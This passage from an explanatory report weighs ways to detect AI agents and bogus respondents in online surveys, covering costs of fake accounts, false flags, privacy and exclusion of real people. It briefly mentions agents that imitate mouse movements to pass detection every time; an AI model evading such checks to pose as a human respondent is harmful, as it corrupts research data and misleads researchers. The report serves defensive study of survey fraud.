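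The calculation assumes that each survey gives a new chance of detection, but an agent that has learned to imitate mouse movements may pass every time. An adversary who wants to influence a poll also may not care about profit. 52 accounts at $50 each would cost $2,600, although the panel would also have to select those accounts for the poll. Litman found people buying and selling MTurk worker identities on Facebook, and Westwood points out that verifying a person's identity doesn't guarantee that the same person completes the survey.

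Repeated checks also make it more likely that an honest participant will be wrongly flagged. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, an honest person who takes 100 surveys has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A platform that closes accounts at the first flag would eventually exclude most of its regular participants, so platforms need to combine evidence from several surveys before acting.

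### Privacy and wrongful exclusion

The signals that are hardest to fake are often the most intrusive. CloudResearch records every session on its survey platform, including mouse movements, and its panel uses device fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its technical characteristics. Westwood warns that identity checks raise particular concerns in surveys on sensitive subjects. People who have just uploaded a passport may answer less frankly, or not at all.

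WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log only the pattern of input, such as typing or pasting, and to check that any use of IP addresses complies with EU data protection rules. Logging only the pattern limits what researchers can detect. They can count how often someone pastes without recording the text, but they need the text to apply one of Xu and Malkin's rules, which looks for people who copy a question and then paste in text from elsewhere. Xu and Malkin recorded what participants typed and told them so in advance.

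Preventing chatbot use can also make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29% of participants gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. About another 14% of responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that some participants had disabled the tracking.

Harder questions also exclude real people. Westwood expects complex language or logic tasks to remove people with less education and non-native speakers. In a survey of 1,000 respondents, ten of them agents, the visual illusions that Prolific tested would catch all ten agents but wrongly flag about 287 people. Mouse tracking doesn't work on phones and would probably flag people who navigate by keyboard because of a disability.

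*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested three ways to remove bogus respondents from a November 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults: trap questions, CloudResearch's screening system and matching respondents to a national voter file. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method did so reliably. Matching to the voter file, which required names and contact details, made the estimates less accurate because it removed valid respondents.
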